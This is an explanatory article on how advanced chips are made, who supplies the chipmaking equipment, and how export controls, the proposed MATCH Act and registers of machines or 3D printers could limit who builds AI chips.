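# Tracking chipmaking equipment and 3D printers to limit who can build advanced chips

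## How advanced chips are made and who supplies the equipment

Chipmaking equipment, which official texts call semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), turns thin discs of silicon called wafers into computer chips. A chip factory, or fab, holds hundreds of these machines, and the most advanced fabs make the processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that train and run AI models. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan build nearly all the machines needed to make such chips. For this reason, some researchers and governments want to limit who can make the chips by recording and licensing the machines.

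Chipmakers name each generation of their process, or node, in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means denser circuits, but the number stopped being a measurement long ago. In an industry roadmap for the 7 nm node, for example, the part of the transistor that nodes were traditionally named after is 20 nm long.

### One wafer through a fab

A wafer is a slice from a cylinder of very pure silicon. Advanced fabs use wafers 300 millimetres across, about the size of a dinner plate, which hold from a few dozen to several thousand chips. AI processors are so large that only about sixty H100s fit on one wafer.

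The fab builds all these chips together, layer by layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to *How microchips are made*, a primer from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography. Each layer has to line up with the one beneath it to within nanometres. The wafer goes through the same sequence of machines for almost every layer.

A deposition machine first covers the wafer with a thin film of metal to carry current, insulator to block it, or semiconductor. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography scanner then shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern for this layer. The scanner's lenses or mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the photoresist. The scanner prints one small field, shifts the wafer, and prints the next.

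With the most common kind of resist, the areas struck by light become soluble. The fab bakes the wafer and washes those areas away, leaving bare film in the shape of the pattern. An etching machine removes the bare film, usually with reactive gases, while the remaining resist shields everything else. At some layers, an ion implanter then fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts electricity. This step creates the transistors, the tiny switches that make up every chip (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). The fab then strips off the old resist, cleans the wafer and repeats the process.

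Between these steps, inspection and measuring machines check for faults, because a fault in any layer can ruin the chip. If each of 100 layers independently spoiled just 1% of the chips on a wafer, only about 37% would still work at the end. Engineers call this share the yield, and much of the skill of running a fab lies in raising it. Dust is one cause of faults, so the air in a typical cleanroom holds at most ten particles of 100 to 200 nanometres per cubic metre, and none larger, whereas a modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles in the same volume. The whole process takes up to four months according to ASML's primer, and up to six according to ASML's *2025 Annual Report*.

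When the last layer is done, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into separate chips, and a packaging plant mounts each one on a substrate, a small baseboard that carries signals in and out. A phone chip is then nearly finished. An AI chip, however, has to pull enormous amounts of data from memory constantly as it runs, and ordinary memory chips elsewhere on the circuit board cannot deliver the data fast enough, so the industry uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A memory maker stacks several memory chips and joins them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. The packaging plant then places the stacks right beside the processor, typically on a shared slab of silicon dense with wiring.

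Making an AI chip requires a processor fab, a memory fab, and a packaging line that can join their products. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They buy much the same kinds of equipment as processor makers. Memory companies accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

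### Why 7 nm chips need multi-patterning, and what EUV changes

Lithography sets the limit on how small the circuits can be. The limit follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the smallest feature the scanner can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else engineers can tune. It cannot fall below 0.25 for a pattern of repeating lines printed in one exposure.

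The industry relies mainly on immersion DUV, which uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. "Immersion" refers to a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which bends light more than air does and raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35. With these values, the formula gives a minimum line width of about 36 nanometres, though in practice a single exposure can print lines of about 38, with gaps of the same width. A single exposure therefore cannot print the features specified in the roadmap for the 7 nm node, which include metal lines of about 18 nanometres and 15-nanometre fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors.

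Chipmakers get round this with multi-patterning, building up one layer through several rounds of patterning. The simplest version splits the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Alignment is critical, because at this node the second set of lines must land within about four nanometres of its intended position.

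Another version avoids most of that risk. The fab prints a line, coats it with a film that clings to both sides, and then etches away the line, leaving two thin walls in its place. Without a second exposure, this halves the spacing from 38 nanometres to 19, which is close to, but not quite, what a 7 nm chip needs. Repeating the process halves it again to 9.5. Further exposures then cut the long parallel lines into the separate pieces that a circuit requires.

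TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and many others, produced its first 7 nm chips this way, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, still does. But the extra rounds take time and money and create more chances for a fault. They also make chipmakers rely more on deposition and etching machines, which now shape the finest features along with the scanner.

EUV, or extreme ultraviolet lithography, instead improves resolution by using light with a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres, which is about a fourteenth of immersion DUV's. Resolution improves by less than that because EUV optics have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but the formula still gives a limit of about 10 nanometres, compared with 36 for immersion DUV. A layer that needed several rounds of patterning with DUV can often be made with one EUV exposure, which ASML says reduces the number of masks and process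 steps and improves yield.

Fabs use EUV for the layers with the finest features and print the rest with older DUV machines. At the newest nodes, the tightest layers may still need multi-patterning, with two or three EUV exposures each. ASML's latest model, High-NA EUV, raises the numerical aperture to 0.55 to reduce that need. Intel and Samsung plan to use it in production from 2028, and TSMC from 2030 or 2031.

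### What the machines and the fab cost

A new fab costs $10–20 billion, and equipment makes up 70–80% of that, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A chipmaker therefore spends $7–16 billion on equipment before selling any chips from the fab. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to a US congressional subcommittee in favour of tighter controls, gives the same share. McGuire takes it from an essay by the writer Brian Potter on how to build a fab, so the two figures may have a single origin and are best treated as one estimate.

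According to IAPS, single machines cost from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million, with EUV scanners the most expensive. ASML's sales give a firmer idea of what customers pay. In the third quarter of 2026, it sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. Higher quoted prices are probably for the High-NA model. Tom's Hardware doesn't give a separate figure for immersion DUV scanners, but it reports that the 104 other lithography machines ASML sold that quarter brought in €4.3 billion, or about €41 million each. Since 59 of those were simpler types, an immersion scanner must cost well above that average.

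The number of machines sold each year is small. ASML sold 48 EUV systems in 2025, four of them High-NA, and 279 DUV systems of all kinds, according to *Financial performance*, part of its annual report. For 2026, the company planned about 65 standard EUV machines worldwide.

### Who makes the equipment

| Equipment | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Prints the finest layers | ASML (Netherlands) |
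| Immersion DUV lithography | Prints most other demanding layers | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) |
| Older lithography | Prints layers with larger features | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
| Coating and developing | Applies the resist and washes it off after exposure | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Deposition | Lays down thin films | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
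| Etching | Removes film to leave the pattern | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Ion implantation | Adjusts how well silicon conducts | Applied Materials and Axcelis (US) |
| Cleaning | Removes residue and particles | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan), Lam Research (US) |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds faults and checks dimensions | KLA and Applied Materials (US) |

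Five of these firms, ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, hold 80–85% of the world market, by McGuire's figures. Chinese makers had 3.2% in 2023. McGuire also gives the leading firms 100% of the market for inspection tools and for advanced tools in several other categories. That figure can be right only if it counts American and allied companies together, because smaller specialists also supply some of these tools. The Japanese firm Lasertec, for example, makes tools that inspect the masks used in EUV.

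The same countries have led the chipmaking equipment market for years. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, an early brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, already described Dutch and Japanese firms as dominating lithography, and American and Japanese firms as dominating deposition, etching and inspection. It called lithography the primary choke point for China and the other types of equipment secondary ones.

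### Why lithography is in so few hands

Part of the reason is that EUV light is hard to make and handle. Inside the machine, lasers hit 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, each about 30 micrometres across, and turn them into a plasma that emits the light. Air absorbs EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses almost perfectly polished mirrors instead of lenses. According to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), the machine weighs about 180 tonnes, has 100,000 parts, and travels in 40 containers aboard 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

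EUV lithography took decades to develop. Researchers in the United States began experimenting with the underlying optics in 1981. When Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented an early result in 1986, his audience seemed not to believe that he had made an image. American national laboratories, Bell Labs and Intel worked on the idea through the 1990s, and Intel approved $200 million for it in 1992. The first consumer devices with EUV-made chips went on sale only in 2019. IAPS puts ASML's own effort at 17 years and €6 billion. That span is shorter than VerWey's three decades because it leaves out the years when EUV was only a research project.

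A rival would have to reproduce ASML's suppliers as well as ASML itself. The company reportedly makes only about 15% of an EUV machine and relies on some 5,000 suppliers for the rest. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors. Trumpf, also German, supplies lasers for the light source, as does Cymer, an American company that ASML bought. VerWey stresses how international the machine is, calling it "Dutch in name only". Many of these suppliers have spent decades learning to make one part for one customer.

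The small market also discourages new competitors. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, across all its products, and sold 48 EUV machines. A newcomer would face development costs on that scale with only a handful of possible customers, all of whom already own ASML machines and have tuned their processes around them. DUV machines are easier to develop, and Nikon sells immersion scanners as well as ASML, but that still leaves buyers with only two established suppliers.

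### Licences, lists and registers

Governments have a few legal tools for influencing where these machines go. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls. It keeps a list of sensitive goods, and a company needs an export licence, or government permission, to ship a listed machine to a restricted destination. Officials may approve the application, so a licence requirement is not in itself a ban. The outcome depends largely on their review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve.

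BIS uses the Entity List to restrict exports to particular organisations. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods, even where a neighbouring company could buy the same machine freely. BIS listed the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and SMIC in 2020. Huawei is also on the list.

Registration is a lighter duty. The holder of a machine must tell an authority that they have it and where it is, and update the entry when it moves or changes hands. The owner can still sell it unless another rule forbids the sale.

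## The argument for tracking chipmaking equipment

The case for recording or licensing these machines has four steps:

1. Advanced AI needs a very large amount of computing power, or compute.
2. That much compute requires advanced chips in large numbers.
3. Nobody can make such chips without a few kinds of machine, which come from a few suppliers and are too large and costly to move unnoticed.
4. Whoever controls the machines can therefore limit who makes the chips, and so who can build advanced AI.

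The history of AI supports the claim that AI needs large amounts of compute. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the compute used to train top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training one of today's most capable models may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the processors that run most AI.

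Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett collects estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slow end, a training run that takes 100,000 GPUs now would take about 1,200 in four years. At the fast end, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. This range is too wide to predict how long a limit on machines would remain effective. And because a finished model can run on just a few GPUs, the limit has to take effect before someone trains a dangerous one.

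Critics of compute limits also point to distributed training, in which many small clusters of chips train one model over the internet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents this way. Distributed training threatens data centre inspections much more than equipment controls, because the scattered chips still have to be made in a fab. But it does make compute less dependent on advanced chips if people can pool older chips or ones already sold, such as gaming cards.

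The claim about machines is strong for EUV scanners, which only ASML sells. It is weaker for older equipment, since SMIC makes 7 nm chips with immersion DUV. China is also trying to build its own machines, and Ansari found very different assessments of its progress. One put Chinese chipmaking "generations behind" in areas such as EUV, while another described Chinese chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be right, because a country can make good chips on imported machines. Any way of making useful chips without the big machines, including 3D printing, would also weaken this step of the argument.

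There are practical objections to the claim that controlling the machines gives control of the chips. Refusing to sell new machines does nothing about those already in fabs. Restricted buyers may get new machines through third parties, or rent chips in someone else's data centre. Even a perfect register of machines would miss the chips already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that roughly a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips are unaccounted for.

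### Two aims that need different registers

Supporters of equipment controls have two goals, which they often don't separate. One is to keep a rival state, in practice China, behind in chips and AI. The other is to enforce an international agreement that limits AI everywhere, including in the countries that wrote it.

Much of the American policy debate is about China. Ball (2025) told the US House of Representatives that America had set out to deny China advanced AI chips but not "the machines that make the machines". In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) argue that China's hardest bottleneck to overcome is fabricating logic chips, which do calculations. They want a presumption of denial for lithography exports to all of China.

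For this purpose, a government needs a register of exports that records each machine sent to a foreign buyer, who received it and where it ended up. The register would not need to include the scanners in Intel's American fabs, because the government isn't trying to keep Intel from having them.

An agreement would need those scanners on the list as well. If the United States and China each promised to cap their output of AI chips, neither would have much reason to believe the other's promise unless it could check the other's fabs. Barnett makes this kind of mutual checking a condition of any lasting restraint. The register would have to cover every holder, because an export register would omit machines that have never crossed a border, machines that changed hands inside one country, and machines that China built for itself.

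Some authors pursue both aims. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* argued that control over chip production would let the United States and its allies ensure safe and ethical use of the technology, and also recommended limiting China's access to the supply chain. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes pursuing the two aims in stages. The allies would first keep control of the most advanced hardware, then turn that control into a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would accept limits on risky training and withhold the best chips from everyone else.

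The first stage may undermine the second, because a country shut out of the market has a strong reason to build its own machines, and if it succeeds, it has less reason to join. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation. But the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that sales also help China catch up, because Chinese engineers learn from the imported machines and the servicing that comes with them (CNAS, 2026). Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on how close China already is to making the equipment itself.

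### What the treaty proposals include

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI. Only two include export controls on fab equipment: one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues (2025). Three others, by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, include fab inspections. The remaining three have neither. By contrast, six of the eight would track chip production, and seven would keep a registry of where the chips are.

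By this count, no proposal combines equipment controls with fab inspections, which is slightly unfair to Al Ramiah and colleagues, who call for on-site inspections of suppliers and fabs. Their proposal also comes closest to a published register of equipment. An international body would list critical items, and firms would have to declare them and record transfers. They offer their list only as a starting point, but it includes EUV scanners and omits immersion DUV scanners and etching machines. That omission is serious because SMIC has used those machines to make advanced chips.

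Scher and colleagues propose an agreement whose members could sell chips and chipmaking equipment to each other but not to outsiders. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, but equipment sales would not. This is because an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, so selling one affects a country's AI capacity for a relatively short time, whereas a chipmaking machine keeps producing new chips.

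Any such scheme fails if someone can build a fab in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten say that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex, and they expect this to stay true in the coming years. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the same point earlier in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* about "ghost chips", meaning untraced chips from an undeclared fab. If Anyone Builds It, in its notes to the draft treaty article *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, likewise calls the supply chain hard to copy in secret. All three sources infer this from how difficult or concentrated chipmaking is, so together they make one good argument rather than provide three separate pieces of evidence.

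The argument for tracking chipmaking equipment gets weaker as the compute needed to do serious harm falls. An agreement of this kind sets a compute threshold and tries to monitor every collection of chips above it. As algorithms improve, the threshold has to come down. Once fewer or less advanced chips are enough, a secret fab no longer has to match TSMC. It can be smaller, use an older process and waste most of its wafers.

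The number of wafers a secret fab would need to make is already small. At about sixty H100s to a wafer, 10,000 of them would take fewer than 200 wafers if every chip worked, and fewer than 2,000 if only one in ten did. The bigger obstacle is that the fab needs many different machines to finish even one wafer. This is probably the best reason to track the machines, and Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking equipment alongside chips to strengthen control over fabs as the threshold falls.

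They don't treat tracking the equipment as urgent, because they expect hidden data centres to defeat an agreement sooner. Satellites can usually pick out a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s by its cooling plant, but one with the power of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. A fab would be easier to find than such a container. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility. It sets aside law, commerce, sovereignty and how China and the United States would check each other, which is where a register of every holder would meet the most resistance.

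### Keeping the supply chain narrow, or stopping it

*The Closing Window* starts from an advantage that governments could lose, the concentration of the chip industry. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, thinks it is worth protecting because it leaves few factories to watch. Tracking new chips as they leave those factories is much easier than finding chips already sold. If chipmaking spread to many more places, governments would struggle to reverse the change.

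Barnett therefore wants export controls to stop equipment spreading to more countries. At a minimum, governments should allow exports only to places likely to comply with a future inspection regime. It is unclear whether China would qualify. Barnett thinks an agreement could plausibly be built around the United States and China, which would require China to be a willing member, but China is also the main target of current controls on equipment.

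*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, an earlier MIRI paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), lists five measures aimed at chip manufacturing and rates how ready the technology is for each. "High" means no technological hurdles remain, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototypes exist.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
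| Watch for the construction of new fabs | High |
| Restrict equipment and materials | Medium |
| Inspect fabs and keep them under surveillance | Medium |
| Shut fabs down in a way that others can verify | High |
| Check that new chips contain the required control mechanisms | Low |

The grades are the authors' preliminary estimates, but they indicate that shutting a fab down, and proving it, is technically easier than controlling what goes into it. This is inconvenient for a register, because satellite images and electricity readings can show that a fab has stopped without anyone needing to know where each machine is.

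The paper's "chip production moratorium", which builds on this, would pause the production of new AI chips worldwide, and rival states could each check for themselves that the others had complied. Barnett and colleagues think an early enough moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades. When they wrote, they expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so each year of waiting would leave more chips that the moratorium wouldn't cover. A moratorium would also cost far more than a register, which lets fabs keep operating. Tracking machines is worth the extra effort mainly to governments that want chip production to continue under supervision.

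### The comparison with uranium enrichment

Ansari's taxonomy grades 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. Ansari is somewhat more optimistic about chipmaking equipment and rates restrictions on it as deployable now, probably because the controls on ASML's EUV scanners already exist. Chips that meter their own use would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. Equipment controls could cover part of that wait if chipmaking stays concentrated for long enough. Ansari roughly guesses that the concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one.

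The taxonomy compares these controls with the rules on nuclear technology. Governments restrict equipment for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, as well as the weapons themselves, because a state that can make its own weapons material no longer needs a supplier. Advanced lithography could play a similar role in AI. Both technologies are expensive, have civilian and military uses, and depend on a narrow supply chain.

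Ansari calls the parallel imperfect and lists problems with the wider comparison between nuclear and AI controls. Radiation can reveal nuclear material at a border, but chips emit no comparable signal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, relies on the consent of member states and cannot enforce the rules itself. The nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps. Anyone who obtains a trained AI model can also copy it, which is impossible with plutonium.

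The border problem is less severe for equipment than for chips, since an EUV scanner takes up 40 shipping containers. But a scanner that prints phone processors can also print AI processors, so a register would show who could make AI chips, and inspectors would still have to find out who was making them. Inspectors don't have this problem with uranium, because they can measure how far a plant has enriched it and so tell reactor fuel from weapons material.

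### The missing case for 3D printers

These proposals don't cover 3D printers. The list by Al Ramiah and colleagues is detailed enough to include specialty gases and the quartz parts inside process chambers, but it does not name printers. No one has published a developed case for registering printers to control chipmaking.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett raises the possibility of a new way to make AI chips without today's massive fabs. Barnett calls such a breakthrough speculative and unlikely in the near term, since chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed and new methods have historically taken decades to mature. A 3D printer that could make chips this way, or make critical parts for chipmaking machines, would weaken the claim that advanced chips depend on a few traceable suppliers.

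## How export controls on chipmaking equipment work

Several governments license the export of chipmaking equipment, but none is known to keep a full register of it. A register would build on those licences and would also have to cover whatever they don't.

ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion DUV scanner assembled in the Netherlands, shows how the rules fit together. It isn't ASML's most advanced scanner, but with multi-patterning it can help make 7 nm chips. If SMIC orders one, whether ASML may ship it depends on whether the model is on a control list, what the fab will use it for, who the buyer is, whether US law applies to it, and who may service it afterwards.

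### One scanner through five tests

Export control lists describe machines by their technical features. For immersion scanners, the most important feature is overlay, the alignment accuracy that multi-patterning depends on. When the Netherlands began licensing immersion scanners in September 2023, it set a cut-off of 1.5 nanometres or better. ASML's NXT:2000i and later models needed a licence, but the slightly less accurate NXT:1980i did not. A month later, BIS announced a cut-off of 2.4 nanometres, which also covered the NXT:1980i and the older NXT:1970i.

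A list-based control covers every buyer in a restricted country. A maker of car chips in China needs the same licence for a listed scanner as a maker of AI processors, though the licensing authority can treat their applications differently.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will use an item for. It can cover any item under American jurisdiction, even an ordinary pump or valve, if the exporter knows that the item will go to a fab making advanced chips. BIS sets the threshold for logic chips at the 16 or 14 nm node and has separate limits for memory. A scanner may therefore be allowed for a 28 nm production line but not for a 7 nm line. A scanner such as the NXT:1980i can work on either line, so the control relies on what the buyer says it will do and whether it then does it.

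**Who is the buyer?** SMIC is on the Entity List, but BIS applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, and said it would review other items case by case. An EUV scanner clearly met that description, but an immersion scanner arguably didn't, because fabs also use it for older chips.

A listed company can also get around end-user controls by buying through a subsidiary with a different name, unless BIS has listed the subsidiary too. A 2025 BIS rule extended the controls to affiliates of listed companies, but President Trump agreed that year to suspend it for twelve months. In return, China suspended new controls on rare earths and made other concessions, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X that opposes tighter legislation.

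The last two tests matter only if the scanner is "subject to" American export rules. A machine built in the Netherlands usually isn't, but it can become so in two main ways.

The de minimis rule compares the value of the controlled American parts in a product with the value of the whole product. For shipments to China, the usual threshold is 25%. If a €50 million scanner contained €10 million of such parts, its share would be 20% and the rule would not apply. The American content of an EUV scanner that a Chinese customer ordered during Trump's first term fell below the threshold, so Washington could not block the sale directly. Instead, according to amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, American officials shared an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse.

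BIS can also lower the threshold, as it did in October 2023 when it set it at zero for scanners in the NXT:1980i's class, so that a single controlled American part was enough to bring one under US controls. This applied only if the scanner was going to an advanced fab and the exporting country had not already put the model on its own control list. The Dutch government added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to its list in September 2024, and ASML told shareholders that licensing of both would move from the US to the Dutch government.

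The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to foreign goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that are made in a plant whose main equipment is such a product. The Trump administration used a version of the rule against Huawei in 2020 to stop foreign fabs from making chips for the company with American tools. In December 2024, BIS applied a version of the rule to chipmaking equipment. This version also covers foreign machines because of the chips inside them. Nearly every chip in the world is designed or made with some American software or tools, so nearly every modern machine could be covered.

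BIS then exempted a group of allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, in recognition of existing Dutch and Japanese controls. It did not exempt South Korea, Singapore or Malaysia. BIS has chosen not to apply its rule as widely as it could, so whether an NXT:1980i can be shipped from the Netherlands to SMIC is still mainly a Dutch decision.

Export controls can also restrict who services a machine after delivery. A lithography scanner needs spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment. Since October 2022, American citizens, residents and companies have needed a licence to support advanced fabs in China, wherever the equipment comes from. American spare parts can also need licences. But a Dutch or Chinese engineer fitting a part made in Europe may fall outside both restrictions. ASML can therefore continue to maintain a machine it delivered earlier, even if an identical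 one would now be considered too sensitive to export.

### How the rules grew

| Date | Government | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Stopped ASML's first EUV delivery to China |
| October 2022 | United States | End-use control on advanced fabs in China; limits on support by Americans; some deposition equipment added to the control list |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of equipment |
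| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, and for some deposition machines |
| October 2023 | United States | More listed equipment, including scanners in the NXT:1980i's class; zero de minimis threshold for these; more destination countries |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | 24 more types of equipment; foreign direct product rules for equipment; 140 additions to the Entity List; controls on high-bandwidth memory |
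| April 2025 | Netherlands | Licences for some measuring and inspection equipment |

The October 2022 US export controls set the pattern for later ones by targeting China's ability to make advanced chips, not only particular military customers. Because the United States acted alone, the controls had limited reach. American firms faced restrictions on many sales to advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell equipment that their own governments had not listed.

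In October 2023, BIS tried to close part of that gap by extending its controls to individual Dutch scanners. In December 2024, it created a much stronger tool but exempted the main allies. In both cases, BIS used the threat of American jurisdiction to encourage allies to adopt their own controls. The transfer of NXT:1980i licensing to the Dutch government suggests that this can work, although the transfer took almost a year.

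### Where the American and allied rules still differ

The largest difference from American controls is that Dutch and Japanese controls rest mainly on lists of equipment. Japan's list does not name China, but requires individual licences for most destinations outside a group of favoured countries. Neither government has a close equivalent of the Entity List for chipmakers, or of the American rule that covers unlisted items bound for an advanced fab. A Japanese company can therefore sell an unlisted machine to a fab that an American competitor is not allowed to supply.

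A model on the Dutch list can still be sold. The Netherlands prefers targeted, case-by-case licensing to blanket restrictions, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). This lets the government approve an NXT:1980i for a factory making older chips and refuse one for SMIC's most advanced lines, but it leaves open what happens if the buyer later changes its process.

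IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 of these machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Much of this trade was lawful because the rules left many models and buyers unrestricted, so these figures do not measure smuggling. Some restricted chipmakers have also reportedly obtained equipment in breach of the rules.

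Servicing makes the difference more important because the installed machines will be useful for years, and a tighter rule on new sales would leave them running. This is the main reason American lawmakers want to control maintenance as well as exports.

### What the MATCH Act would change

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the bill's sponsors want to stop both America and its partners from selling adversaries "chokepoint" equipment that those adversaries cannot build themselves. The sponsors also complain that allied suppliers win Chinese business that American firms have to refuse.

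The bill controls the most important equipment across all of China, regardless of the buyer. It also controls almost anything that particular Chinese facilities might buy, including unlisted machines and parts. Both controls also apply to Russia, Iran and North Korea, but China is plainly the target.

The countrywide control would make most of the earlier tests unnecessary for the NXT:1980i. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) covers all immersion DUV scanners, so it would no longer matter whether a Chinese-owned fab planned to make AI processors or car chips. The first draft of the House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), also includes every such scanner "regardless of overlay", which would end the long argument over whether the cut-off should be 1.5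 or 2.4 nanometres.

The countrywide control would exempt foreign-owned fabs that already exist in China, such as Samsung's memory fab in Xi'an. Fabs that foreign companies build in China after the law takes effect would not be exempt.

The facility controls centre on five Chinese companies. Two of them, SMIC and Huawei, appeared in the earlier rules. The others are Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory; ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes the working memory used in computers; and Hua Hong, a contract chipmaker. The Senate bill covers all their facilities, including those that make older chips, and extends to subsidiaries, affiliates and many joint ventures. It also covers Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, so that American and allied parts don't help China build replacements.

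Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that under the proposed law, end-user controls would automatically cover a subsidiary that SMIC created next year. Officials would not have to find it and add it to the Entity List first, and they would lose much of their freedom to approve sales to the named companies.

The limits on servicing could affect machines already in use more quickly than any ban on new ones. The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and maintenance advice, whether provided in person or remotely. ASML would need a licence to service a scanner at a restricted facility, even if it had sold the scanner legally years earlier. Under the Senate bill, the government would have a policy of refusing such licences.

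### What happens if allies do not agree

The bill starts with diplomacy. American officials would identify the equipment and facilities to control, then ask each "allied supplier country", most importantly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt rules with the same practical effect as the American ones. The allies could write their own laws to do this.

If an ally did not comply by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that ally's companies. One way would be to claim jurisdiction over foreign machines because they contain American technology, which would mean withdrawing the exemptions that the Netherlands and Japan now have. Another would be to restrict an American component and bar manufacturers from using it in machines for China. The House text gives deep ultraviolet light sources as an example. This threat is credible because ASML's subsidiary Cymer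 makes them in California.

A Dutch export licence would then be necessary but no longer enough. As Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen* explains, the United States would add its own restriction for companies whose machines contain American hardware or software, without overruling Dutch law. If the ally adopted equivalent rules, the United States could lift its own, but it would have to restore them if the ally then weakened its controls.

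ASML could also face contradictory orders. Under decrees China adopted in 2026, foreign companies risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+. ASML might therefore break Chinese law if it stopped maintenance to comply with US orders.

### How the House and Senate texts differ

The House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced the original House draft with the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate bill stayed closer to the original draft.

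| Provision | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Review of export licences | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with a less clear standard |
| Immersion DUV | Named in full | Covered through control-list numbers |
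| Cryogenic etching equipment | Named | Not named |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Not named |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Some press accounts give allies 150 days and others eight months because the Senate and House deadlines differ. If the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, the Senate deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and the House deadline on 28 August 2027. The longest permitted extensions would move them to 28 August and 27 October, respectively.

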